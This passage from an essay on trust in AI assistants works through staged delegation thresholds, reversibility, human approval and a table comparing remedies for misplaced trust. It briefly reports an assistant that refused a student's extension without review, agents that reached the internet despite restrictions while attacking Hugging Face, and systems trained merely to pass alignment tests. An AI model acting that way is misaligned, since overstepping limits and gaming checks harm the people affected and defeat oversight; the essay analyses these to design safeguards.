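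A good record alone doesn't justify moving to the next stage, because the reliability required depends on the stakes. The threshold for delegation given earlier, *L*/(*B* + *L*), rises with *L*, the loss from a bad result. The table uses invented losses and a benefit, *B*, of 5 throughout. Its last column gives the number of consecutive successes needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the assistant meets the threshold.

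| Action | Loss if it goes wrong | Required reliability | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a meeting time | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Move a meeting | 50 | 90.9% | 32 |
| Refuse an extension | 500 | 99.0% | 302 |
| Delete student records | 50,000 | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

An assistant with 100 successes and no failures qualifies for the first two actions but not the others. The successes must also come from the same kind of task. No realistic performance history would justify letting an assistant delete records without approval.

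Making an action reversible reduces *L*. Suppose the software waits ten minutes before sending each refusal, and the academic catches half of the bad ones in that time. The average loss from a bad refusal falls to 250, the required reliability falls to 98.0 per cent, and about 150 successes are enough.

Approval works the same way, but only if people check carefully. In the planted-error experiment, people noticed about 31 per cent of missing steps. If the academic caught only 31 per cent of bad refusals, the required reliability would still be 98.6 per cent. People may also start approving without checking if they are asked too often, which is a reason to reserve approval for cases that need it.

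The software then has to recognise those cases. In the earlier example of routine and unusual emails, suppose the software holds some of the unusual ones for the academic, and the held emails bring neither gain nor loss. It would have to hold at least about 70 per cent of the unusual emails for delegating the rest to be better than leaving all the mail unanswered.

The assistant shouldn't be the only judge of what is unusual. It treated the request for an extension as a question about deadlines, so it might not have flagged the request as unusual. A fixed rule based on the action, such as holding every refusal to a student for review, doesn't depend on the assistant's understanding, but software outside the assistant has to enforce it. Restrictions can fail, as they did when the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet even though they were supposed to be unable to.

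### What each remedy changes

A remedy for misplaced trust should make people trust an honest assistant more than a dishonest one. Researchers could test this by giving participants an honest or dishonest version of the booking assistant, with or without the remedy, and measuring whether the remedy widened the difference in trust. The experiments on integrity and uncertainty did not test this, because Mehrotra and colleagues used an equally accurate assistant in every group, and Di Scala and colleagues had no users.

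| Remedy | Effect on trust | Effect on alignment | How it could improve only appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly cues | More accurate if bad systems can't easily copy them | None directly | Rich developers buy impressive features |
| Integrity explanations | Higher, but little evidence of better choices | None | Developers add talk of honesty |
| Stated uncertainty | Unknown for CERTA | None directly | The system hedges on everything |
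| Alignment tests | More accurate where the assumptions hold | Better if developers fix what they find | Developers train the system to pass |
| Outside governance | More accurate if evaluators are independent and have access | Better if evaluators can force changes | Companies sign principles and ignore them |
| Staged delegation | Little known, but less harm when trust is wrong | None | Users approve without reading |

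Of these remedies, only tests and outside governance give developers a direct reason to make a system better aligned, but both take time and most users control neither. The academic can immediately limit what the assistant does. If a rule had held every refusal for review, the academic would have seen the email to the student before it was sent, whatever the assistant's priorities were.
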